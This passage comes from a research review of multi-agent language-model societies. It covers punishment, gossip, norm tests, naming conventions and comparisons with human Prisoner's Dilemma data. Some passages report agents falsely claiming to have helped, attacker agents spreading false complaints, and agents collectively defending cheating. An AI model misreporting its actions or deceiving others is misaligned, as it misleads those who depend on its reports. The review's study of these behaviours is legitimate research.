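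When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told that 1 was positive and 0 negative. Even with that convention, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages. In theory, an honest 1 or 0 is enough to sustain cooperation, so the words probably helped because agents could also learn from them what behaviour others expected.

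### Paying to punish

A player who refuses to help a free-rider keeps the payoff they would have given up by helping. In a public goods game, however, withholding a contribution hurts everyone. Costly punishment avoids this by letting a player give up some of their own payoff to reduce one particular player's payoff. But it creates a second dilemma, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe in their public goods experiment. Everyone gains when punishment deters free-riders, but only the punisher gives up payoff to make that happen, so each player would prefer that someone else punish.

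Vallinder and Hughes added punishment to the donor game by letting a donor spend some of its resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, and their societies ended up much poorer. Every unit spent on punishment removes three units from the society, so frequent punishment must deter a lot of selfishness to be worthwhile. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.65% of encounters, with little effect.

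Societies of Claude agents became richer on average when agents could punish each other, and cooperation grew substantially in more of the runs. But the agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. If that figure covers both games in every generation, it amounts to about four punishments in 7,200 encounters. So few punishments can hardly explain the gain. The prompt warned agents that others might punish them, and this threat may have been enough to produce it. The gain could also be chance, because there were only five runs and their results varied widely.

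Other experiments suggest that models often don't think of punishment or don't use it well. In 30 discussions about what rules their society should have, the agents in *Internal vs. External* (2026) never proposed that members give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. They proposed only penalties that an overseer or the simulation would apply. Rules developed through an evolutionary search did include punishment between members.

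Agents that can punish others may target the wrong players. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found that Qwen2.5 agents often punished those who contributed most, although the 32-billion-parameter version targeted low contributors. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) let agents in groups of four spend 1 point to remove 3 from another member. Punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, whereas it raised them in a well-known human experiment.

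### Punishment over dinner

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, studied punishment in the diner's dilemma. Friends agree to split the bill and then each order a budget or a premium meal. Ordering the premium meal is defection, because the others pay most of the extra cost. Eight Llama 3 70B agents ate in two groups of four and each followed one of four assigned strategies:

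- Reluctant cooperators defect until someone punishes them, then cooperate for good.
- Easy-going cooperators always cooperate and never punish.
- Cooperator-punishers cooperate and punish defectors.
- Moralists also punish anyone who fails to punish.

The moralists' rule is a metanorm, a term Axelrod introduced for a rule about enforcing other rules. It addresses the second dilemma by penalising agents who leave punishment to others. After each meal, agents compared payoffs and could copy a more successful agent's strategy. The researchers ran each combination of starting population and punishment costs once, for ten meals.

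| Reluctant cooperators at the start | Costs left to the model | Target loses 3, punisher 1 | Target loses 6, punisher 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain | Moralists take over |
| 3 of 8 | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists take over | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remain |

Explicit punishment costs eliminated the reluctant cooperators in both populations. The switch between the two columns on the right probably means little, because once no defectors remain, moralists and cooperator-punishers earn the same and chance decides which of them spreads. Chance has a large effect among eight agents, especially since an agent that compares itself with another 3 points ahead has a 95% chance of copying it.

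The agents followed their assigned strategies and never ordered the wrong meal, so their willingness to punish came from the prompt. The experiment shows that punishment can spread through copying once some agents use it, much as Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's mathematical model predicts, but not that language models would start punishing defectors by themselves.

### When agents punish the punishers

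Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, left more of the decision to the agents. They adapted a game by Axelrod in which players take a test and can cheat. An honest test earns about 50 points, and cheating adds about 30. After the scores come out, the agents take turns speaking and can punish someone by name, in which case the punisher loses 20 points and the target loses 90. Cheating therefore raises an agent's score on average if it is punished less than once for every three times it cheats. An agent that punishes a cheater only loses points by doing so, unless others would punish it for staying silent. If the chance of that is above 20/90, or about 22%, the agent loses fewer points on average by punishing.

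The agents all used GPT-4, and each agent's prompt gave it scores from 1 to 7 for boldness and vengefulness. The researchers ran each type of group ten times. Agents punished most when both scores were high, but even then the runs differed greatly. In one, everyone punished one another, while in two others nobody punished anyone.

In two of the ten runs with bold and vengeful agents, almost everyone cheated, and the others punished agents who had punished cheating. They said that punishing cheating disrupted order. In two more runs, after an honest agent punished a cheater, another cheater retaliated on the first cheater's behalf.

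Horiguchi and colleagues present their results as evidence that agents formed metanorms, including punishment for agents who don't punish cheating. But the runs they describe in detail show agents defending cheating. Both are rules about who may punish whom, but they have opposite effects on cooperation. This is consistent with Boyd and Richerson's model, in which punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour that is already common, even if it is harmful.

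The researchers also let traits evolve for 40 generations, in which the two highest-scoring of the seven agents left extra copies. Boldness and vengefulness settled around intermediate values, and punishment became more common and then declined. In another version, agents had short written personalities instead of numerical traits. Cheaters soon disappeared in two of the five trials, but cheating remained common in another.

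In principle, punishers could recover their costs by earning other agents' trust. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) tested this with GPT-4o agents. People tend to trust someone who has paid to punish selfish behaviour. The agents showed this tendency only when the researchers gave them individual personalities and told them to consider what their partner's past behaviour revealed. Without that instruction, they trusted everyone equally, so punishing did not improve an agent's reputation.

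### False reports and undeserved bad names

Reputation also depends on the accuracy of the information agents share. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, agents sometimes praised those who had refused to help or criticised those who had helped, but cooperation remained high for most models. The researchers then added an agent that always refused and never sent messages. As complaints about it accumulated, the others helped it less and less.

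A harder test used two attackers who never helped but praised each other and spread false complaints about everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers. The more capable agents compared the messages with their own experience and discounted the false ones, a defence that depends on having enough experience. When donors could also report on themselves, weaker models sometimes refused to help and then claimed to have helped, which eventually lowered their own payoffs.

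Even without deliberate lies, mistakes can trap a population in defection. Wei and colleagues identified 128 pairs of judging rules and strategies that keep cooperation stable in groups of three. Under 12 of these, the population can end up in either of two states, one where most players have good reputations and one where almost nobody does. The second state can persist because players with bad reputations either can't recover or can do so only by cooperating in a group that includes a player with a good reputation, and such groups rarely form when few players have one.

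In the cases that Wei and colleagues analyse, observers wrongly assign a bad name 5% of the time and a good one only 0.01% of the time. The trap disappears when observers are not much more likely to assign bad names by mistake than good ones, because an occasional undeserved good name gives others a chance to recover. The leniency that makes language models poor at excluding free-riders could therefore help a group recover from false accusations.

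Agents can also disagree about who deserves a bad reputation. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) reviews earlier theory according to which no rule for judging others keeps cooperation stable if everyone forms opinions independently. Sharing opinions reduces disagreement, but it can also lead a whole group to agree on a false opinion. In Wu's own simulations, which used agents trained by trial and error instead of language models, cooperation depended on how far opinions spread.

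## When a shared pattern of behaviour counts as a norm

A norm is a regularity of behaviour that a group's members maintain by how they treat those who follow it and those who break it. A group can therefore cooperate in nearly all of its moves without having a norm of cooperation. For example, GPT-4o almost always contributed to single-round public goods games when it answered directly, so a society of its copies could start out cooperative before any agent had reacted to another. To identify a norm, researchers need to know why agents cooperate as well as how often.

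### Three tests

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose a definition that requires no knowledge of how agents think. They adapt it from research on animals, where Evan Westra and colleagues had warned that definitions based on human psychology could miss norms that arise in other ways. A pattern counts as a norm if it passes three tests:

1. Behaviour becomes more uniform across the population.
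2. The uniformity depends on the agents' power over one another. They must be able to influence each other, have something at stake, and be able to improve or worsen what others have at stake. If the pattern disappears when researchers take this power away, the agents were maintaining it.
3. Repeated runs under similar conditions can settle on different patterns.

As an exception to the second test, a pattern that persists without enforcement still counts as a norm if the same group enforced it earlier, as when people have internalised a rule.

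Animals in a dry landscape may all drink at the same water source, but this pattern fails the second test because the landscape explains it. High-speed trading shows why the third test is necessary. Trading firms compete to react first to price changes. A dedicated cable cut the round trip for messages between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links later cut it to 8.5. Each firm's speed reduces its rivals' profits, so the firms sustain the pattern themselves. But every market with this design moves towards the fastest speed that technology allows. A firm that held back would lose to the first one that didn't, and no firm can punish another for being fast.

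Calvano and colleagues ran a simulated market of pricing algorithms 1,000 times with identical settings. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars, but the prices they settled on varied from run to run. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri makes the related point that norms can turn the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma from a game with one equilibrium into a game with several.

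### Conformity without enforcement

Anagnou and Salge apply their tests to two experiments. The first, *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2025), adapts Solomon Asch's studies in which people gave wrong answers to agree with a group. In the prompt, several supposed participants all give the same wrong answer to a question that the model answers correctly on its own. The model switched to the wrong answer in many cases, and more often when the majority was larger or the model was less certain.

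The model's conformity is not a norm, because the other participants are only lines of text and cannot react to what it does. Anagnou and Salge suggest that the model reproduces a habit from its training data, which people wrote in communities where disagreement had consequences. A later experiment by Bito and colleagues supports this. Five of six models conformed more when, for example, the ballot was named, the vote would count in a performance review, or the peers would remain colleagues. Such a habit could become a norm if other agents could actually reward agreement or punish dissent.

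### Groups that settle on a name

The second experiment is the clearest case of groups of language model agents reaching different results. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. A program repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its last five interactions but wasn't told it belonged to a larger group. A match earned the same points whatever the letter, and nothing rewarded agreement across the whole population.

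Populations of all four models still came to share a single letter, and so did a population of 200 agents. The winning letter varied between runs, but some letters won much more often than others. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to Q and M. Individual agents with no history showed no statistically significant preference for either. The table shows which letter each model's populations settled on in 40 runs. It also shows how many committed agents, which always used the other letter, were needed to overturn an established choice.

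| Model | Runs ending in M | Runs ending in Q | Committed agents to overturn M | Committed agents to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 0 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 0 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 14 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 4 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The preference for M developed as agents gained experience. After playing M against a partner's Q, then Q against a partner's M, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M next 85% of the time. When the researchers swapped the letters in this history, it chose Q only 45% of the time. As agents met others with more experience, differences like this pushed the whole population towards M.

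Anagnou and Salge conclude that the naming convention is a norm, although they consider its pass on the third test weak because of this bias. In the two-letter version, neither Llama 3 nor Llama 3.1 passed. Claude has the best case for passing, since chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The available names also matter, since F won only 24 of the 40 runs when Llama 3's populations chose between F and J instead.

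The committed agents show how firmly a group holds to its convention. Everyone else switched once the share of committed agents passed a threshold, and below it the population stayed mixed. The threshold was about 25% in a similar experiment with people and 21% for Claude. For the other models, it depended heavily on which letter the group was using. Llama 3.1's populations abandoned Q without outside pressure. Llama 3's populations never settled on Q by themselves, but they kept using it if they all started with it. Under the third test, Q is not an alternative for Llama 3, because a pattern must be reachable from similar starting conditions as well as stable.

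As populations grow, separate runs can also become more likely to end in the same norm. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how likely four models were to choose each of two words after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five interactions. They used these probabilities to simulate thousands of agents without running the models each time. When GPT-4o populations chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs ending in "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the population grew.

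Size has this effect because early luck is less likely to outweigh a slight bias in a larger group. If each agent independently chooses M with a probability of 51%, Q will still be the more common choice in about 38% of groups of 24, but in only 2% of groups of 10,000. Depending on the model and the words, the size at which every run that reached agreement chose the same word ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000. Above that size, Anagnou and Salge no longer count the convention as a norm.

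*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studied opinions in groups of 20 to 500 agents. In larger groups, the agents' built-in preference tended to weaken, while the pull of the majority stayed about the same or grew slightly. A large group of these agents might therefore keep whichever opinion was common at the start.

### Applying the tests to a Prisoner's Dilemma society

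Suppose a society plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and 60% of its moves are cooperative. To apply the first test, we need each agent's cooperation rate early and late in the run. The agents may share a pattern if each of them cooperates about 60% of the time, but not if 60% of them always cooperate and the rest never do.

Most studies publish only averages, but Li and Shirado tracked GPT-4o and o1 separately in mixed groups and found that the two models' contribution rates moved closer together. Societies made up of copies of one model are harder to test, because the agents may behave alike before they interact. The Moran process always passes the first test, because each run continues until all the players are the same kind.

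The second test requires two versions of the experiment, one of which stops agents from reacting to what others have done. Liu and colleagues included such a condition by hiding the record of past rounds. Mistral-7B still cooperated in most of its Prisoner's Dilemma moves without this record, so most of its cooperation was a tendency it had before the game began. Llama 3.3 hardly ever contributed to the public good unless it could see past rounds, so its contributions depended on what others had done.

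These games had only two or three players. The gossip experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes closer to a society because its agents kept changing partners. Most models gave no help without gossip.

Hiding information also prevents agents from imitating one another, so a fall in cooperation doesn't prove that rewards and punishments had sustained it. Researchers have to measure what agents do rather than what they write. Anagnou and Salge warn that an agent may apologise after a sanction and promise to change, then carry on as before.

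The third test requires many runs that last long enough to settle, with a separate result for each. If one run in ten ends in a different pattern, five runs have a 59% chance of missing it, while forty have a 1.5% chance. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so their results can't be used for this test. Claude's mixed results in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game suggest more than one possible outcome, but five runs are too few to be sure.

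In studies that use the Moran process, different players win across hundreds of runs, but in a population of 12, luck alone can produce this even without enforcement. Payoffs that favour whichever kind of player is already common are better evidence of multiple stable outcomes. Willis and colleagues measured such payoffs for ChatGPT-4o, and aggressive players won some runs from a balanced start. With the same payoffs and the same start, aggressive players would die out every time in a very large population. A pattern could therefore pass the third test in a small population and fail it in a large one, as in the naming game.

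Most of these experiments tell agents to earn points, so even a society that passed all three tests would not show which norms agents form when left to themselves. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a purchasing agent that has to "get a good deal" and also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent. Nobody scores it on either, so its training influences which one it treats as important. They propose comparing prompts that state payoffs with prompts that leave the agent to judge what matters.

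### Recall from training data

Agents may also reach a known result because their training data described it. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises this objection to the naming experiment. Barrie and Törnberg showed the experiment's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the models recognised the situation. Most identified a coordination game and knew that the best move after a match is to repeat the same choice. The models were less able to predict that the whole population would converge. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the agents in the experiment may only have reproduced published findings, and that their behaviour can't show whether they did.

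*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* points out that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options after a match, which makes another match more likely. In their reply, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue that this rule treats all names alike, so it can't explain why some names win more often.

The researchers' main argument against recall is that an agent can recognise the game without knowing which name the population will adopt. When they questioned the models, every reply assumed that the game had only two players. If agents had permanently kept the first name that worked, different pairs would have kept different names and the population would not have agreed on one. Agents following a memorised outcome would also have ignored the committed minorities.

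This reply is convincing about the choice of name, but less so about individual moves. After a first match, Llama 3.1 agents repeated their choice 99.4% of the time, which fits the strategy the models output when prompted for one. After a mismatch, they switched 97.3% of the time, which helps explain how separate pairs could come to agree.

The objection applies more strongly to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose a game whose options are equally good because prior knowledge has less influence there than in games with a known best strategy. In informal trials of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer, most models generated statements that they relied on published research. The literature on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also contains ready-made advice to cooperate first and then reciprocate.

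Disguising a game does not reliably stop models from recalling it. In a study by Willis and colleagues, models wrote strategies from game theory even when the prompt described a trade negotiation. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models played disguised versions of simple games such as tic-tac-toe about as well as the originals, and often named the hidden game in their reasoning. The prompts in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) call the two moves blue and yellow and never name the dilemma, but a model could still recognise it from the payoffs.

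New games leave less to recall, and *CHBench* (2025) includes 11 randomly generated ones. In classic games, a model that remembers Tit-for-Tat can apply it whatever the exact payoffs are. In Ong's experiment, models proposed Tit-for-Tat even after the payoffs of the two actions were swapped. This weakens the argument in *CHBench* that classic games don't pose a problem because each is a whole class of games rather than one example that a model could memorise.

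Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that recall could not have helped their agents much, because matches ended at random, some opponents moved partly at random, and the literature contained no games against these rival models. These conditions make memorised sequences of moves useless, but an agent could still use a memorised strategy such as Tit-for-Tat, which can be played against any opponent in a match of any length. Gemini's defection in very short games also matches the standard advice for a single round.

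They also point out that the models played in very different styles, although all had presumably read the same literature. This shows that the literature doesn't make every model play the same way, but models could still draw different lessons from it, especially if they were trained differently.

The agents' written explanations are stronger evidence of reasoning. In one, Gemini noticed that its opponent was alternating between cooperation and defection, which it could only have learned from the match itself, and used the pattern to predict the next move. In another, it cited Tit-for-Tat's past success as a reason to cooperate. The agents therefore seem to have combined recalled strategies with reasoning about the current match. The tournaments can't show whether they would have discovered reciprocity without having read about it.

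A pattern that agents recall can still be a norm, since people also learn norms from others. Barrie and Törnberg mention research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach equilibrium outcomes in coordination games. If agents had only memorised that cooperation is good, they would keep cooperating when nobody could respond, and their society would fail the second test. Agents that had all memorised Tit-for-Tat could pass it, because they punish defection themselves. They would be less likely to pass the third, because they would probably reach the same outcome in every run.

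## How closely the simulations match human behaviour

A simulation can resemble a human group in its average cooperation rate over time, in how much individuals differ, or in how each player responds to others. A match on one of these doesn't guarantee a match on the rest. For example, a simulation may match the first two even if its agents choose at random while the people they represent react to what their neighbours did.

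### The human experiment

In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) had 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 Spanish high schools play the game simultaneously. They placed 625 students on a square lattice, a grid on which everyone has four neighbours, and 604 on a heterogeneous network, where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. In each round, a student chose one of two colours, which stood for cooperating and defecting, and played that choice against every neighbour. With each neighbour, the student earned 7 units if both cooperated, 10 if only the student defected, and nothing otherwise.

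This is a "weak" Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player whose neighbour defects earns nothing whether they cooperate or defect. *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* explains that researchers had chosen the same payoffs for an earlier experiment to make the game more cooperative.

The students kept the same neighbours for 51 rounds. On both networks, cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to 40% and then slowly to about 30%. The students then played another 59 rounds in which their neighbours changed every round.

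Students responded to what their neighbours did, but not to what their neighbours earned. If a share m of a student's neighbours on the lattice had cooperated in the last round, the student's chance of cooperating was about

0.457 + 0.122m after cooperating, and 0.350 − 0.149m after defecting.

When all four neighbours had cooperated, a student who had also cooperated did so again 58% of the time, but one who had defected cooperated only 20% of the time. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this moody conditional cooperation. They think it explains why the network made no difference, since clusters protect cooperators only if players copy successful neighbours. The students look slightly more consistent in the data than they were, because the computer moved for anyone who took longer than 20 seconds and usually repeated that student's last choice. It made about 10% of the moves.

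### The same game with language models

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* used the same networks, payoffs and numbers of rounds as the experiment with students. Nine open-weight models first played on the lattice, and their cooperation rates differed widely. Llama 4 Scout came closest to the students' average, so the researchers used it for the main comparison. The prompt called the moves green and brown, and described the agent as a high school student and its neighbours as human. It also instructed agents to maximise their earnings, whereas the students' instructions only explained how choices affected earnings.

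The table gives average cooperation rates, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets.

| Network and neighbours | Students | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Heterogeneous, fixed | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Lattice, changing | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Heterogeneous, changing | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

With fixed neighbours, the agents' cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and it was similar on the two networks, as it was among the students. The agents did less well at reproducing the effect of changing neighbours. Students cooperated less on both networks when their neighbours changed, while the agents cooperated less on the lattice and more on the heterogeneous network. (The students always played this part second, so experience may explain some of their decline.)

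In three of the four conditions, the agents also varied much less than the students in how often they cooperated. Some variation arises by chance even among identical players. If every player cooperates with the same probability p in each of 51 rounds, the standard deviation of their cooperation rates is √(p(1−p)/51), which is 6.4 percentage points at the agents' average on the lattice and 6.8 at the students'. The actual standard deviation there was 6.9 points for the agents, little more than chance would produce, and 17.0 for the students, far more than chance would produce. On the heterogeneous network the agents varied about as much as the students, perhaps because the agents had different numbers of neighbours.

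The researchers also ranked the players in each population by cooperation rate and measured the average gap between players of the same rank. On the lattice with fixed neighbours, the gap between students and agents was 10.1 points. Simulated players who cooperated at random, all with a probability equal to the students' average rate, came closer to the students, with a gap of 8.5 points. They were also closer than the agents in two of the other three conditions. The random players had the advantage of starting from the correct average, but the agents still reproduced the variety among students no better than a model whose players differed only by chance.

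The response rules differed even more. On the lattice with fixed neighbours, the agents' chance of cooperating typically differed from the students' by about 40 percentage points after a cooperative move and 24 after a defection. Students who had just defected cooperated less when more of their neighbours had cooperated, whereas agents who had just defected cooperated more. The agents' responses hardly changed across 20 repeated runs.

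The study also reports that students on the lattice repeated their last move 64.0% of the time, and agents 57.9%. Combined with the average cooperation rates, these figures imply that students cooperated about 51% of the time after cooperating and 28% after defecting, and that agents cooperated just under 30% of the time after either move. On average, an agent's own last move hardly affected its next one, so the agents lacked the "moody" part of the students' behaviour.

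### Choosing the best of nine models

The match in average cooperation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose Llama 4 Scout for having the closest match. Suppose that none of the nine models played like people and that each one's average was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. A single model would then have a 16% chance of landing within 8 points of the students' average. The chance that at least one of the nine would do so is

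1 − 0.84⁹ ≈ 79%.

The eight models that matched human behaviour less closely are evidence too, because they played the same game under the same rules. The wording of the prompt was also a choice, and according to the study, telling agents that their neighbours were human substantially changed how they played.

The model was not chosen for how well it matched the spread between individuals or the response rule, so these are fairer tests, and the agents did worse on both. The similarity between the two networks is also a fairer test. The agents passed it, but agents that ignored their neighbours completely would have passed it too. A stronger test of the average would be to choose a model and prompt using one human experiment, then use them to predict the results of another with different payoffs.

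### Adding random players

Some students may have played without a stable strategy. To imitate this, the researchers replaced 20% of the agents with players that cooperated or defected at random with equal probability. On the lattice, they also tried other percentages of random players. The figures in the table are differences from the students' results in percentage points, so lower figures mean a closer match.

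| Random players | Group average over time | Individuals of the same rank | Response after cooperating | Response after defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8 | 10.1 | 39.7 | 23.7 |
| 20% | 10.9 | 8.1 | 25.5 | 18.0 |
| 50% | 5.7 | 3.7 | 9.6 | 14.0 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 11.9 | 3.5 | 18.1 |

With 20% random players, three of the four measures improved and the group average got slightly worse. The simulated round-to-round changes also followed the students' more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.28 to 0.47. But on the heterogeneous network, the gap between individuals grew slightly. The researchers suggest that models of human cooperation may need to include some inconsistent or non-strategic play.

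The largest improvement, in how often players who had just cooperated did so again, has a simpler explanation. Students cooperated again between 46% and 58% of the time, depending on their neighbours, and a random player does so 50% of the time. Replacing agents with random players therefore brings this measure closer to the students', whatever the reasons for the students' choices. The match on this measure was best when only one player in ten was a language model agent.

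### Fixed and changing partners

A useful simulation should also respond to a change in conditions as people do. In *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments*, Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022) had 92 people play 100 rounds with the same partner and 96 play with a partner who changed every round. Players didn't know how long the game would last. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector earned 4 and the other player nothing. According to *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, people cooperated in 56.1% of moves with fixed partners and 28.5% with changing ones. Theory predicts more cooperation with fixed partners, because players can retaliate only against someone they meet again.

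Here too, individual players varied widely around the average. Montero-Porras and colleagues sorted the players with fixed partners into three groups: 30 who mostly experienced mutual cooperation, 30 who mostly experienced mutual defection, and 32 with mixed experiences. Many players spent the first 25 rounds trying different moves before settling into a pattern. One pair defected together for the next 50 rounds and then cooperated in the last 25. Some people played roughly like Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay Lose-Shift, but they seldom followed either rule strictly.

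*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* tested whether five small open models would, like humans, cooperate less with changing partners than with a fixed one. None came close to the human drop of 28 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round in both conditions, and Falcon's cooperation rate always stayed above 87%. Gemma had the largest drop, from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing ones, which could easily be chance in games of 100 rounds. Llama 3.1 and Phi cooperated more with changing partners, and Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%.

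The study is limited to one human dataset, one set of payoffs and one game per model in each condition. In the condition with changing partners, the researchers told the agent that its opponent would change, but the opponent it played had no memory and could not react to earlier moves. The people in that condition played against others who were learning as they played. With fixed partners, the models saw the whole history, while people saw only the last round on their screens. The results therefore show that these five models did not reproduce the contrast under these prompts, but they do not show how larger models would respond.

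Other models differ in how they respond when conditions change. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) notes that GPT-4 did not respond to the continuation probability, which affects human cooperation in repeated games more than any other parameter. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, almost stopped cooperating in Payne and Alloui-Cros's shortest games.

Separate studies also differ in software, payoffs and instructions, so comparing their results does not isolate the differences between people and models. *Playing Against the Machine* avoids this problem by having 234 people play either a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 or another person, with the same software and payoffs. Akata and colleagues' trial had no comparison group of people playing each other.

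Models cooperate more than people in some studies and less in others, so researchers can't correct for the difference with a fixed adjustment. *Playing Against the Machine* cites several studies in which models cooperated more than people, and most of the five small models did too. But Llama 4 Scout cooperated less than the students in three of four conditions, and in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, GPT-3.5 agents failed to sustain cooperation in settings where people usually do. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies that compare models with people in strategic games. All of them report at least one difference, but few publish enough detail to calculate its size. More capable models don't necessarily match people more closely. In one of the fifteen studies, GPT-4 played less like people than GPT-3.5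 did.

### Why models may vary less than people

Part of the missing variety comes from the design of the simulations. Every agent on the lattice was a copy of one model with nearly the same prompt, whereas the students were 625 different people. Changing the prompt's description of the agent made little difference, but the alternatives mentioned only being a student, gender or both. Randomly varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, didn't increase the variety either. Phelps and Russell's roles, such as the philanthropist and the ruthless trader, produced large differences between agents, but using them requires the experimenter to decide how many agents of each kind to include.

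Training may narrow the range of behaviour further, because companies train models to give replies that people rate as helpful rather than to reproduce everything people do. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a cooperative reply and 40% prefer defection. A model trained only to maximise its average rating would cooperate every time, while one that matched the raters' preferences would cooperate 60% of the time. Companies usually limit how far this training can move a model from its earlier behaviour, so the narrowing may be only partial.

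Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, trace the lack of variety to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They argue that this favours common expressions over rare ones and produces an "average persona". They cite a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers much less often than people did. However, a perfect predictor of text would give rare answers as often as people do, so prediction alone doesn't have to remove variety.

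In the network study, Llama models modified to weaken their safety training cooperated at different rates from the originals. This suggests that safety training affects behaviour, but it doesn't show that training reduces variety in behaviour. Researchers could test this by having the same model play before and after its training for helpfulness.

Many studies would not detect that their simulations show too little variety, because they don't check for it. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies, 14 of which compared their results with human data. All 14 compared the average, but only nine compared the variety, and most of those nine found less variety in the simulations than among people.

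### Planning trials with people

These simulations are most useful for exploring many designs cheaply before testing a few with people. The student experiment required 42 schools, supervising teachers and payments of up to about €40 per person. With agents, the researchers could repeat the 625-player game 20 times, and they could just as easily have changed the payoffs or the number of rounds. Trial runs might also reveal confusing instructions or a design that produces no interesting behaviour.

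A simulation can help with this even if it is inaccurate. Suppose a team has 40 ideas for raising cooperation, of which four work, and can test only four with people. If it picks four at random, it has a 36% chance of testing at least one that works. If simulations let it discard half of the ideas while keeping three of the four that work, the chance rises to 51%. The trials with people would then show which of the four tested ideas fail.

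How far researchers can trust a simulation depends on what they want to learn. When agents vary too little, Wu and colleagues recommend drawing conclusions only about general patterns in the group, not about exact rates or individual decisions. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* argues that a simulation that matches average human behaviour may help forecast results under very similar conditions, but that predicting the effect of an intervention requires the right response rule, which the agents lacked.

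The greatest risk is that a simulation will lead a team to reject a design that works. A team that relied on the five small models would have found little reason to keep partners together, although people cooperated almost twice as often with fixed partners. Also testing a few of the rejected designs with people would help a team find such mistakes.

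## What the experiments imply for human societies

Language model agents could affect human societies in at least three ways. Agents may act for people in systems that many others share. People may copy the assistants and instructions that bring the best results, which would spread some kinds of behaviour and drive out others. Dealing with agents may also change how people treat one another. Each of these effects depends on its own assumptions, but none requires agents to behave like people. The simulations can therefore be relevant even though *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* found that agents can match a human group's cooperation without matching the individuals in it.

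### Assistants that share a service

A calculation shows the conflict in Willis and colleagues' example of a shared online service. Suppose 100 assistants, each acting for a different user, share a service that can answer 1,000 requests a minute and drops any excess at random. If each assistant sends 10 requests a minute, the service answers them all. If one sends 20 while the others send 10, it gets about 19.8 answers and the others get about 9.9 each. If they all send 20, each still gets 10 answers, but half of all requests fail and everyone waits longer. An assistant that sent 10 while the others sent 20 would get only about 5 answers. Each assistant therefore gets more answers by sending more requests, whatever the others do, just as a player in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma does better by defecting.

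The games' results apply to such a service only if the assistants decide how much to use, their users don't correct them, and the owner doesn't change the rules. The assistants must also behave like the tested models, but *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found large shifts in behaviour between versions. Willis and colleagues think it realistic that users won't intervene, because the decisions come too quickly and too often for anyone to approve each one. Users can supervise only the general instructions.

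Automated systems have already damaged shared resources. Willis and colleagues cite crawlers, programs that download web pages, which competed to collect training data from small code-hosting sites. The crawlers sent so many requests that some sites went down. The case shows that the incentive problem is real, but it reveals little about how language model agents reason, since a crawler doesn't need a language model to overload a site.

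### Users who copy what pays

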